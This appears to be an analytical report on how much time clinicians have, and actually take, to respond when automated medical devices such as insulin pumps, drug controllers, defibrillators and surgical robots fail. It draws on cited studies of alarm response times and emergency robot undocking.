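Suppose an insulin pump's user has a blood glucose level of 100 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. Doctors regard a level below 54 as serious. If the level keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach 54 in (100 − 54) ÷ 2 = 23 minutes.

The treatment takes up much of that time. Sugar by mouth usually takes 10 to 15 minutes to raise the level. Stopping the pump helps even less in the short run, because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. The sensor also lags behind the blood, because it measures the fluid under the skin. With a lag of 5 minutes, it shows 100 when the blood is already at 90, which leaves 18 minutes. The sugar needs 10 to 15 of those, so the user has 3 to 8 minutes to wake, understand the alarm, find something sweet and eat it.

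If the alarm sounds only when the sensor shows 70, blood glucose is already at 60 and will reach 54 in 3 minutes. Even someone awake with a glass of juice in their hand would be too late to stay above that level. The limit is cautious, since many people come to no lasting harm just below it. But if a child is asleep and the parents have to hear the alarm from another room, the delay could easily use up the margin.

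### Survival lost while waiting for a shock

In ventricular fibrillation, the chance of survival keeps falling, with no single moment at which time runs out. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who had a witnessed cardiac arrest outside hospital. Each additional minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6 percent lower chance of leaving hospital alive.

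This fall is relative, so a patient who starts with a 50 percent chance loses 3 percentage points in the first minute and slightly less in each minute after that. After ten minutes the chance is 50 × 0.94¹⁰, or about 27 percent. At the same rate, a rescuer who hesitates for 30 seconds before pressing the button of a semi-automatic defibrillator reduces the patient's remaining chance by about 3 percent.

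The Dutch estimate is lower than the loss of 7 to 10 percentage points a minute for patients who receive no chest compressions. Eighty-four percent of the Dutch patients received cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before the ambulance crew arrived.

The 6 percent estimate probably also understates the harm of delay, because the study included only patients who were still fibrillating when someone first recorded their rhythm. Fibrillation gradually fades into a flat line that a shock cannot correct, and the estimate leaves out patients in whom this had already happened. Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, report that about 85 percent of arrests had a shockable rhythm in one early series, but only about 60 percent did in other series where four to eight minutes had passed.

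The review by Pagnoni and colleagues also describes cardiac arrests in Las Vegas casinos, where staff could fetch a defibrillator quickly. Of the people who received a shock within three minutes of collapsing, 74 percent survived, compared with 49 percent of those who waited longer. Cells begin to suffer 60 to 90 seconds after circulation stops, and irreversible brain damage accelerates after about four minutes without CPR.

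Delays in defibrillation may affect children in hospital differently from adults. *Association Between Time to Defibrillation and Survival in Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 477 children with a shockable rhythm and found no link between the time to the first shock and survival. Many arrests in children begin outside the heart, for instance with a breathing problem, so a shock may matter less to the outcome. This is not enough evidence to conclude that a child can wait, but a survival curve from adults does not give a reliable time limit for a paediatric device.

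### How long other patients can wait

When a patient under anaesthesia stops breathing, the time available depends mostly on how much oxygen the lungs hold and how fast the body uses it. Doctors often take a blood oxygen saturation of 90 percent as the limit, because saturation falls steeply below it. *Personalizing Peri-Intubation Oxygenation in Patients at Risk of Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* (Paternò, La Via and colleagues, 2026) gives the average time to reach this limit as 97 seconds in newborns, 160 seconds in children and 382 seconds in adolescents. The usual textbook estimate for adults who have breathed pure oxygen beforehand is about eight minutes if they are healthy and about three if they are severely obese.

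An automatic ventilator that fails in the middle of an operation may leave less time than this, since patients on a ventilator often receive a mixture with much less oxygen. Illness shortens the time further. Paternò and colleagues describe critically ill patients whose lungs hold less oxygen and whose bodies use more of it, so that even a brief drop in oxygen can lead to cardiac arrest. The time available to answer the same alarm on the same model of ventilator may differ fivefold between a newborn and a healthy adult.

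Staff can lengthen this window by letting oxygen flow into the airway while the patient isn't breathing. *Apnoeic oxygenation in morbid obesity* reports a trial in which most patients' oxygen levels didn't fall below the limit during the 18 minutes the researchers allowed. Results in children are less consistent. *Apnoeic oxygenation during paediatric intubation* cites one study in which the median time before saturation fell below 95 percent rose from 127 to 202 seconds with added oxygen, and another that found no significant difference. Extra oxygen only postpones the deadline, because carbon dioxide keeps building up.

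In major bleeding, the time available depends on how much blood the patient can lose and how fast they are losing it. An adult has about five litres of blood, and losing 40 percent of it, or two litres, is immediately life-threatening. That takes 20 minutes at 100 millilitres a minute and four minutes at 500 millilitres a minute, a rate that bleeding from a torn large vessel can exceed. A child weighing 20 kilograms has only about a litre and a half, and would lose 40 percent of it in six minutes at the slower rate. In keyhole surgery the practical limit comes sooner, because blood can cover the camera or hide the torn vessel while the patient's total loss is still small. A surgeon who takes over at that point has to find the source before closing it, which adds to the time needed.

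Low blood pressure has no sharp limit either, because the harm depends on how low the pressure goes and for how long. For patients in shock, guidelines generally recommend a mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, of at least 65 mmHg. A patient at 62 is in much less danger than one at 45. Studies of surgical patients have linked even a few minutes below about 55 to kidney and heart injury. Sicker patients also have lower pressures, so these studies can't show that the low pressure caused the injury. People with long-standing high blood pressure may tolerate a fall less well.

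For some patients, a pressure below 65 may be deliberate. Sriram and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that injured adults who are still bleeding do better when doctors accept a lower pressure than usual, perhaps because a higher one dislodges clots. If the patient may also have a brain injury, guidelines recommend a higher pressure to protect the brain. A closed-loop controller set to 65 for everyone could treat the bleeding patient too aggressively and call for help too late for the patient who may also have a brain injury. The clinician who starts the device therefore has to set the limit for each patient, and the time budget has to use that limit.

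### Repairing a budget that fails

If the time needed exceeds the time available, the designer can detect the trouble earlier, slow the machine or bring the person closer.

Earlier detection works well for glucose, where an alarm that forecasts a low level 20 minutes ahead can give the user time to eat. Earlier detection can also work in cardiac arrest. Defibrillators usually wait two minutes between rhythm checks because chest compressions disturb the signal, but fibrillation that returns after a successful shock often does so within a minute. *Rethinking the 2-minute rule in adult basic life support cardiopulmonary resuscitation* describes software that reads the rhythm during compressions. In one of the studies it cites, the median time from renewed fibrillation to the next shock fell by 64 seconds. By the Dutch estimate, each minute of delay reduces the patient's chance of survival by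 about 6 percent, though that figure concerns the first shock.

For the surgical instrument, earlier detection is less practical. At 10 millimetres per second, the robot would have to warn the surgeon at least 27 millimetres before reaching any vessel. In a crowded abdomen the alarm would hardly ever stop, and the surgeon would soon ignore it. Slowing down is more practical, because the robot only has to do so near a vessel. Covering the last 5 millimetres at 1 millimetre per second takes 5 seconds instead of half a second, which adds little time unless the robot makes thousands of such approaches.

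Designers can slow a drug controller in a similar way. In their computer model, Sriram and colleagues gave the controller a series of intermediate targets so that the pressure approached the final one gradually. They did this to avoid the harm of an abrupt change, but limiting how fast the dose may rise would also give a nurse more time to catch a false reading. However, the controller would then respond more slowly to a real collapse in pressure, so a designer might allow fast changes only while two independent sensors agree.

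No machine setting slows a haemorrhage or a failing heart, but staff can sometimes slow the harm with chest compressions, extra oxygen or pressure on a bleeding vessel. A time budget can include the time gained this way only if someone is there to give that treatment, and that person may then be too busy to take over the machine.

Bringing the person closer shortens the time needed to notice the problem and reach the controls. The hospital can keep a nurse in the room, or the surgeon can rest a foot on the stop pedal during a risky movement. In the frozen-sensor example, a nurse already at the bedside watching the pump would save at most 30 seconds out of more than five minutes. For the robot, resting a foot on the pedal might save most of the 2.7 seconds, but at the original speed the surgeon would still have only half a second to see the danger and press. If the time needed still exceeds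 the time available after all these changes, the machine has to prevent the harm without a person's help, or it should not perform the function.

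## How fast clinicians respond at the bedside

The time budget for the frozen pressure sensor allowed a nurse 15 seconds to notice the alarm and another 15 to reach the bed. Researchers who filmed nurses at work, or followed them with a stopwatch, have usually found that they took minutes to respond, and some responses took 15 minutes or more.

### From the alarm to the bedside

The most detailed figures come from a children's hospital in Philadelphia. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used cameras in patients' rooms to record 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed responses to 1,185 alarms that might have signalled a threat to life and that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They counted a response when the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. The median response time was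 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on an ordinary ward. A quarter of responses took more than 14.4 minutes in intensive care and more than 22.4 minutes on the ward.

These waits were long, but only 12.9 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care, and 1.0 percent on the ward, required treatment or a second opinion. The researchers also gave preference to patients whose monitors alarmed most. Each ward patient set off about eight potentially critical alarms an hour while nobody was in the room. A nurse who had three such patients and spent two minutes on each alarm would have about ten minutes an hour left for everything else.

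The same group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes for alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room, but 1.2 minutes when the alarm indicated a lethal heart rhythm. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action. Nurses responded to those 50 in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, which says the nurses predicted well which alarms would matter. That is plausible, but an average over at most 50 alarms can't show how often a nurse arrives dangerously late.

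Responses may be faster in adult intensive care, but the evidence is limited. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira (2026) timed 49 alarms over 84 hours in three units in São Paulo and found a mean response time of 2.5 minutes. Three alarms went unanswered for longer than five minutes, two of them for about 14. These three account for more than a quarter of the total waiting time, and they weren't all trivial. One nurse arrived after five minutes and changed a drug infusion, and another took 14 minutes to reach a ventilator and then called a physiotherapist.

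A published median can also leave out slow responses. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed ten infants in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit and recorded 5,451 critical alarms. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds only 26 percent of the time. The paper's median of 55 seconds covers only those responses, so the median for all these alarms must be above 90 seconds. A time budget based on the 55-second figure would reflect only the fastest quarter of responses. However, many of the alarms stopped within ten seconds, and a nurse who stayed away may have seen that the infant had recovered.

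Other alarms get no reaction at all. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) observed two Israeli intensive care units for *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* and counted even a glance towards the monitor as a response. Staff in the adult unit reacted to half the alarms, both before and after the hospital let nurses set alarm limits. In the children's unit the rate went from 65 to 69 percent. The analysis excluded alarms that the observers judged irrelevant, so irrelevant alarms don't fully explain the lack of response.

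Emergency departments have the fastest times, at least for the most severe alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish departments over two months. It measured the time from the start of each alarm until somebody confirmed it on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for less severe ones. A quarter of the less severe alarms went unconfirmed for nearly 15 minutes or longer, although some of these may have stopped earlier because the patient's readings had returned to normal. Confirming an alarm shows that somebody noticed it, but not that anyone treated the patient.

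Infusion alarms are closer to the case of a drug controller. *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* (2025) reports 114,793 alarms from 99 devices in a year. Nurses took an average of 1.8 minutes to respond to air in the line, 2.1 minutes to a blockage or wrong flow rate, and 2.5 minutes to a finished infusion. Each device alarmed only about three times a day, which may have helped nurses respond quickly. But the drug doesn't start flowing again as soon as a nurse arrives. For short-acting drugs, a more useful measure is the time from an infusion's interruption to its recovery, which Waterson and Bedner (2019) took from pump logs in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*.

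### Noticing a change from within the room

An anaesthetist is normally already beside the patient, so most of the delay comes from noticing and understanding the problem. Being close to a monitor doesn't guarantee either. *The Use of Head-Worn Displays for Vital Sign Monitoring* (2021) reviews an experiment in simulated surgery in which participants wearing a head-worn display responded to abnormal vital signs almost twice as fast as those using an ordinary monitor. They also noticed every abnormal value, while the others missed some. Missed values have no response time, so an average over only the detected ones understates the delay with an ordinary monitor.

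Clinicians also need time to read the numbers. In *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor* (2020), anaesthesia staff viewing several patients' numbers on one screen took in a median of 7 vital signs in 10 seconds and 15 in 30 seconds. When animated figures replaced the numbers, the median rose to 11 at 10 seconds but did not clearly change at 30 seconds. A better display may therefore help most when clinicians can look only briefly.

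Earlier experimenters measured attention more directly, by timing how long anaesthetists took to spot an abnormal value or a flashing alarm light. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* (2020) reports that anaesthetists in these experiments were as vigilant when a machine or an assistant kept the records as when they kept them by hand. This is mildly reassuring about automation, but the machine only kept records and did not control treatment.

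Being busy affects what clinicians do after they notice a problem. Sato, Miyashita and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of Mental Workload on the Performance of Anesthesiologists*, had 22 anaesthetists put a simulated patient under anaesthesia while adding two-digit numbers every five seconds. In one scenario the patient also developed an unexpected abnormal heart rhythm. The nine certified specialists all scored the full 4 for key actions, while the 13 trainees averaged 2.7. The trainees also got only 37 percent of the sums right, against 74 percent for the specialists, so they had not neglected the patient to do arithmetic. The experiment did not time the actions, but it suggests that a takeover time measured on unhurried specialists would underestimate the time a busy trainee needs.

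*Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader* compared two ways of keeping records during simulated cardiac arrests. The median time to the first shock was 2 minutes 5 seconds with one method and 2 minutes 37 seconds with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. With either method, about a quarter of the teams took roughly four minutes or more.

### The first shock in a real cardiac arrest

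Even in cardiac arrest, where the need to hurry is clear, treatment is sometimes late. A 2008 study by Chan and colleagues, summarised in a newsletter from the defibrillator maker ZOLL, covered 6,789 adults who had cardiac arrests with a shockable rhythm at 369 American hospitals. The median time from staff recognising the arrest to the first attempted shock was one minute, but 30.1 percent of patients waited more than the recommended two minutes. About 22 percent of those patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 39 percent of the others.

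Patients probably waited longer than the records indicate, because timing began only when somebody noticed the arrest. Staff also recorded times in whole minutes, from clocks that might not have matched. *Association Between Time to Defibrillation and Survival in Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* measured the wait from when the child lost a pulse. The median time to defibrillation was again one minute, and a quarter of the children waited three minutes or longer.

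Defibrillators that monitor patients continuously and shock them without waiting for staff can be quicker than clinicians. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* cites earlier studies in which such devices responded in about 14 to 33 seconds for hospital patients in intensive care, a heart-rhythm laboratory or an emergency department. According to the paper, wrong shocks may be more likely in patients who are up and about.

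Hospitals differ so much in how quickly they defibrillate patients that a national average is a poor guide to any one of them. In *Hospital variation in time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest*, Chan, Nichol and colleagues (2009) found that the usual hospital characteristics explained little of the variation between hospitals. Across 200 hospitals, the adjusted share of delayed shocks ranged from 2.4 to 50.9 percent, according to NEJM Clinician. Delays were less common in hospitals with more than 200 beds and when the arrest happened in intensive care. A device that relies on a shock within two minutes could be acceptable in one hospital and unsafe in another of the same size, and the manufacturer could not tell which from general descriptions of the hospitals.

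### What lengthens the response

Slow responses are often blamed on false and trivial alarms. Bonafide's 2015 study compared response times by how many alarms needing no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the median rose from 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms to 16 minutes after 80 or more, although the 16-minute figure comes from only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slow responses became much slower. Nurses answered three-quarters of alarms within 18 minutes when few needless alarms had come before, and within 58 minutes when many had.

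Researchers call this alarm fatigue, meaning that staff stop reacting to a sound that has often meant nothing. Slow responses can also come from good judgement. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87 percent of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waits half a minute will usually find that the alarm has stopped.

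The 2017 Philadelphia study casts more doubt on fatigue as the explanation. After adjusting for other influences, it found that recent needless alarms made no difference to response time, as Healio reports. Nurses did respond faster to patients who had earlier had an alarm that needed treatment, taking 5.5 minutes compared with 10.7 for other patients. They seem to have acted more on what they knew about the patient than on fatigue. This study deserves more weight because it is larger and better controlled, but its findings are a bad sign for automatic treatment, since a nurse has no reason to hurry when a controller fails after working perfectly all night.

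Workload has a clearer effect. In the same study, nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes and those with several in 10.6 minutes, and everyone slowed slightly with each hour of the shift. The Swedish emergency staff seem to have prioritized the most urgent cases. It took an extra 128 alarms an hour to add one second to the median response time for severe alarms, but only five extra to add a second for less severe ones. Responding quickly may take care away from other patients. In São Paulo, 72 percent of the nurses and technicians whom Diekmann and colleagues surveyed said they interrupted another patient's care to answer alarms.

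Distance matters more because the nurse can't see the patient than because of the walk. Walking thirty metres of corridor takes about 25 seconds, a small part of a ten-minute wait. In the Dutch unit, which has private rooms along a corridor, every critical alarm reached the nurse's handheld device. Nurses said they looked at it, considered the infant's history and then decided whether to go, and only 23 percent said they went straight to the room. The odds of a prompt visit were about a third as high for a ventilator alarm as for a low-oxygen alarm. One possible reason is that low oxygen indicates a problem with the infant, while a ventilator alarm may indicate only a problem with a tube. Joshi and colleagues found this difference in a unit where most infants weren't on invasive ventilation, so it may not hold elsewhere.

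Most filmed studies provide little evidence about nights. The 2015 Philadelphia recordings were all made on weekdays between nine in the morning and six in the evening, and only one of the 49 alarms in São Paulo sounded on the night shift. Yet 71 percent of the arrests in the study of 200 hospitals happened outside weekday working hours, close to the 73 percent of the week that falls outside those hours. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Delayed Defibrillation* (2008), Chan links late shocks to nights and weekends as well as to unmonitored units. *Disparities in Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Time of Day* (2026) found higher mortality after afternoon, night and weekend arrests at a Greek hospital, though slow responses are only one possible cause.

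Sometimes staff hear an alarm but no one takes responsibility for it. The Swedish departments had no staff assigned to the central monitors. Nearly all of the 20 people Johansson and colleagues interviewed thought the whole team was responsible, and most believed the nurse was ultimately responsible. One doctor described colleagues who leave a monitor beeping while the nurse is away because they assume it is someone else's problem. In the Dutch unit, half of the nurses wanted alarms to go to a partner while they were busy with an infant, but they rarely told the partner when they were about to start caring for one.

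### Taking over from an automatic controller

No study appears to have timed clinicians taking over from a closed-loop controller of drugs, fluids or anaesthesia. Trials of these controllers measure how well the controller performs. For example, *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023) reports that the system kept sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation all within range 87 percent of the time, and did no worse than anaesthetists.

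Gholami, Haddad and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation*, want the controller to alert a clinician to take over when the patient does not respond to fluid as expected, much as an autopilot alerts a pilot. They leave the effect on clinical work to future studies, and Sriram and colleagues likewise postpone comparing their blood-pressure controller with human operators. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* (2025) notes that developers have largely overlooked the need for anaesthetists to make even routine mode changes by hand.

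Until somebody does the experiment, times from manual care can stand in for the first part of a takeover, up to the clinician's arrival. In the frozen-sensor example, replacing the 30 seconds for noticing and reaching with the 3.3-minute median from paediatric intensive care adds nearly three minutes, bringing the total delay to 8 to 10 minutes. For the slowest quarter of responses, the total would be more than 19 minutes. If staff came within a minute, as they did on average for the alarms that mattered in Philadelphia, it would be 6 to 8 minutes.

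Which figure applies depends largely on what staff think the alarm means. A nurse might respond quickly to an alarm that sounds once a month and is nearly always right. But a frozen sensor is a technical fault, and technical faults, such as loose electrodes, caused about 85 percent of the alarms in the Swedish departments. These alarms had the lowest of three priorities, and a typical monitor in the two larger departments produced more than 80 of them a day. If a hospital gives the controller's sensor alarm the same sound, staff will have little reason to treat it as urgent.

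Bedside response times also vary far more than those in nuclear control rooms, where the 95th percentile is about 1.6 times the median. In paediatric intensive care, even for patients with few needless alarms, the median was 1.6 minutes and the 95th percentile was 25.1 minutes, almost 16 times as long. A designer who applied the control-room ratio to that median would have allowed about two and a half minutes.

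Most of the alarm times above end when someone arrives or confirms the alarm, so they leave out the work that follows. A nurse called back to an automatic pump may have to find out the current norepinephrine dose and how the patient has responded to it, which a nurse adjusting the drug by hand would already know. The times below are therefore best read as minimum allowances for a similar setting, and a hospital should replace them with its own measurements where it can.

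| Setting | Start and end of the clock | Typical time | Slow responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's intensive care (Bonafide and colleagues) | Alarm to nurse entering or looking in | Median 3.3 min | A quarter over 14.4 min |
| Children's ward (Bonafide and colleagues) | Alarm to nurse entering or looking in | Median 9.8 min | A quarter over 22.4 min |
| Neonatal intensive care, private rooms (Joshi and colleagues) | Alarm to nurse entering | Median over 90 s | 74% not within 90 s |
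| Adult intensive care (Diekmann and colleagues) | Alarm to staff response | Mean 2.5 min | 3 of 49 over 5 min |
| Emergency department, severe alarms (Johansson and colleagues) | Alarm to confirmation on the monitor | Median 11 s | A quarter over 33 s |
| Emergency department, less severe alarms (Johansson and colleagues) | Alarm to confirmation on the monitor | Median 132 s | A quarter over 14.6 min |
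| Adult cardiac arrest in hospital (ZOLL) | Recognition to first shock | Median 1 min | 30% over 2 min |
| Takeover from a closed-loop drug, fluid or anaesthesia controller | Request or alarm to first control action | No measurement found | No measurement found |

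## How fast surgical teams take over from a robot

Staff in an operating theatre are already in the room, so other patients don't delay them, but the robot slows them down. The surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient, looking into a viewer and not wearing sterile gloves. The robot's arms are positioned over the patient and attached to the tubes (trocars) through which the instruments enter the body.

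Taking over from a surgical robot can mean stopping it, taking its controls or reaching the patient's body. Stopping the robot makes its arms hold still, which may be enough if it is about to cut in the wrong place. If a needle is halfway through a stitch, someone has to take the controls and move the instruments. Reaching the patient's body, which is necessary in a cardiac arrest, means pulling the instruments out, undocking the arms and moving the robot away, so that someone can press on the chest or open the abdomen.

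A surgical team may be able to stop the robot or take over its controls in seconds, but usually needs between half a minute and several minutes to reach the patient's body. If an emergency requires hands on the patient, a manufacturer that quotes the time to stop the robot could understate the delay by a factor of ten or more.

### Seconds at the console

The 2.7-second takeover time in the earlier example of an instrument near a blood vessel comes from a driving experiment whose participants were not surgeons. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) had 15 licensed drivers take over a simulated car from the console of a da Vinci surgical robot. The researchers fixed a 3D-printed steering wheel to the console's hand controls and adapted its pedals to work as an accelerator and brake.

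The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant kept their head out of the viewer and typed a text message on a phone. Then an alarm sounded and the simulator gave up control, three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped into the road in two of the four scenarios and stayed on the pavement in the other two, where the alarm was false. One scenario of each kind also had an oncoming car. The researchers had warned participants that needless braking would count against them.

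Takeover time ran from the alarm to the driver's first change in the steering or pedals. It averaged 2.82 seconds in runs that ended in a collision and 2.7 seconds in the others, so a typical driver had about 0.3 seconds left to avoid the pedestrian. Drivers who reacted faster did not collide significantly less often. Most collisions were with the kerb, which suggests many drivers reacted in time but steered badly.

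After each run, participants answered questions about the scene, such as what had caused the alarm and which way the road turned, and the researchers used the answers to score situation awareness. The average score was 3.9 in runs without a collision and 2.8 in runs with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The link was clearer in the last two scenarios, with correlations of −0.60 and −0.55 between awareness and collisions (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Awareness improved slightly with practice, but takeover time did not.

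Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation matters more than noticing it quickly. That is plausible, but their evidence is weak. The participants answered the questions after the run, so a crash may have disturbed their memory of the scene. The link with awareness also appeared in only two of four scenarios, after the drivers had experienced both true and false alarms.

For a surgical robot, 2.7 seconds is probably optimistic for anything more than a stop. The same paper cites times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers who took over a car when there was no immediate hazard. A surgeon who has to locate a needle tip before moving it may also need much longer than a driver who only has to brake. Surgical simulations can't settle the question because they usually measure the time from the emergency until staff reach the patient, not the time it takes just to halt the arms.

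### Reaching a patient whose heart has stopped

Chest compressions are hard to start during robotic surgery because the patient often lies steeply head-down under drapes, in a darkened room, with three or four robot arms attached. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues reproduced this situation in operating theatres in Dresden for *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (2026). They docked a robot to a training model on a resuscitation manikin, let a team of six work for a few minutes, and then showed ventricular fibrillation on the monitor. Six teams went through this three times, though their members changed between rounds.

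In the first round, teams started chest compressions an average of 58 seconds after the cardiac arrest, and the slowest team took 106 seconds. The researchers then discussed the run with each team and introduced a flowchart. The average fell to 47 seconds in a second attempt the same day, and to 32 seconds in an unannounced attempt three to five months later.

The teams saved time before and after undocking, but not on undocking itself, which took about 30 seconds in the first round and 33 in the third. The average time from the arrest to the start of undocking fell from 18.5 to 7.2 seconds, and the time from the end of undocking to the first compression fell from 20 seconds to 6. In the first round, only a third of the teams communicated the emergency as the flowchart requires, and a third turned on the lights. By the third round, 83 percent communicated it properly and every team turned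 on the lights.

The time to the start of undocking is the closest measure of takeover time in these simulations, because it ends when the team first acts on the robot. Untrained teams took about seven times as long as the drivers in the console experiment. Unlike the drivers, they had to recognise the rhythm, tell each other and agree on what to do.

The robot's design also mattered, but it affected undocking time more than the start of compressions. Undocking took 21 seconds with a da Vinci Xi and 41 seconds with Medtronic's Hugo, yet compressions began after 48 and 43 seconds respectively, and that five-second difference could be due to chance. In five of the nine Hugo runs, someone started compressions after all the instruments were out but with one or two arms still attached. This saves time, but Hübler and colleagues stop short of recommending it. Staff in a hurry can more easily see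 whether the robot is fully clear of the patient than whether an instrument is still inside.

Other teams started slower and improved more. *Development of a high fidelity, multidisciplinary, crisis simulation model* (Patki, Nathan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a London team cut undocking from 86 to 25 seconds and kept the improvement when retested six months later. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that went from three minutes to 40 seconds by rehearsing fixed roles and a trigger phrase, "Emergency undock". Since the Dresden teams were already undocking the da Vinci in about 21 seconds, 20 to 25 seconds may be close to the practical minimum for that kind of robot. If so, further training would have to save time in other steps of the takeover.

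A single mistake can cancel out the time a team has saved. In *Simulated life-threatening emergency during robot-assisted surgery* (Huser, Müller and colleagues, 2014), some teams pulled the trocars out of the patient but left them attached to the robot, and then could not move it. *Standardising robotic system setup* (2025) explains that the cart carrying the arms will not drive away while any arm is still docked to a trocar, even one already out of the patient. Staff also need to know where to find the key that opens an instrument's jaws by hand and the lever that frees the cart if the power fails.

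Simulated times are probably shorter than real ones. The Dresden staff had taken part in an earlier study of routine operations, in which undocking took 4.0 minutes with the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes with the Hugo. Nobody was hurrying in those operations, so undocking should be faster in a real emergency, but the staff would also have to avoid tearing tissue, which isn't a risk with a manikin.

Even in simulation, some teams took too long to deliver a shock. The Dresden teams' average time to a shock fell from 102 to 73 seconds, within the two minutes that the American Heart Association recommends, but one team in the second round took 186 seconds. Patki's team needed more than five minutes before training.

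### Reaching a bleeding vessel

A nurse can start chest compressions, but stopping a major bleed may require a surgeon at the table to open the abdomen or chest. Surgeons call this switch to open surgery "conversion." The surgeon at the console first has to stand up, put on a sterile gown and gloves, and cross the room.

Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, timed 21 gynaecological surgeons and trainees from when they recognised a torn vessel to when they began opening the abdomen. The average time fell from 139 seconds before training to 89 seconds after it. The test conditions favoured fast times, because colleagues following a script played the rest of the theatre team, and participants knew by the second test that the researchers wanted them to undock quickly.

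In chest surgery, where a torn artery to the lung can bleed catastrophically, complete teams took longer. In *Emergent robotic surgery conversions* (Bludevich, Fernando and colleagues, 2024), a surgeon deliberately cut that artery in a model containing a pig's heart and lungs, and the team had to convert to open surgery. The surgeon was scrubbed and at the table 90 to 193 seconds after deciding to convert. Removing the instruments took an average of 216 seconds from the first to the last, and undocking the robot took 71. These steps overlapped, so their times can't be added together.

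Trained and untrained teams both averaged 132 seconds to get the surgeon to the table. With only two untrained teams and four trained ones, the study could not have detected a modest gain in speed from training. The trained teams missed 1 percent of critical steps, compared with 10 percent for the untrained teams. One untrained team failed to keep pressure on the bleeding artery while removing the instruments, a mistake that could harm the patient more than a slow undocking.

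At the rate of 500 millilitres a minute used earlier for major bleeding, a patient would lose 1.1 litres in those 132 seconds if nobody compressed the vessel. The robot is often the best tool for compressing it, because an instrument already pressing on the tear can hold it while the surgeon scrubs. The right first step may therefore be to leave that arm in place.

Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 people who work in robotic surgery, most of them surgeons or surgical assistants, to agree on rules for such emergencies. All 40 who voted in the last round agreed that the arm controlling the bleeding should stay in place until the team is controlling it with a keyhole instrument or directly through an open wound. If the team uses a keyhole instrument, the panel wanted the camera to stay in too until the bleeding is under control. *Robotic-Assisted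 Vascular Surgery* (2025) warns that some newer robots can lock their instruments in place if staff remove the camera first.

If the bleeding cannot be controlled, the panel instead advises removing the instruments at once. A bedside assistant with the right training may then open the abdomen and pack it with swabs before the console surgeon has scrubbed. This could save most of the time the surgeon takes to get to the table. The experienced surgeons in Ballas's study said they would have told their assistant to start earlier if the assistant had been a trainee surgeon.

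These rules are expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether they save time. The panel included no scrub nurses or circulating nurses, although circulating staff would have to drive the robot away. To plan a trial, Ryan and colleagues assumed that teams would take 180 seconds on average to reach the patient, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, one team in 20 would take longer than about 4 minutes 40 seconds. Real times probably have a longer tail than a bell curve.

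Surgical teams that convert faster also seem to make fewer errors. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* (Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues, 2024) describes 20 simulated conversions during prostate surgery, in which training cut the time by 55 percent. Teams that took longer made more errors, mostly in the order of steps. These errors may have caused the delays, since staff have to undo a step taken too early.

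Any one operation is unlikely to need an emergency conversion to open surgery. Bludevich and colleagues cite American data in which 6 percent of robotic lung-lobe removals were converted. Emergencies accounted for 18 percent of those conversions, or about 1 in 100 of all the operations. But staff who do this work for years can expect to face an emergency undocking. Two-thirds of Ryan's panel had experienced at least one. So had 7 of 25 nursing staff in *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* (2026), mainly because of power failures and unstable systems.

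The simulations compare as follows. Bludevich and colleagues compared different teams, while the other studies tested people before and after training.

| Study and emergency | Start and end of the clock | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübler and colleagues, cardiac arrest | Arrest to first compression | 58 s | 32 s |
| Patki and colleagues, cardiac arrest | Emergency call to first compression | 101 s | 48 s |
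| Patki and colleagues, cardiac arrest | Emergency call to first shock | Over 302 s | 86 s |
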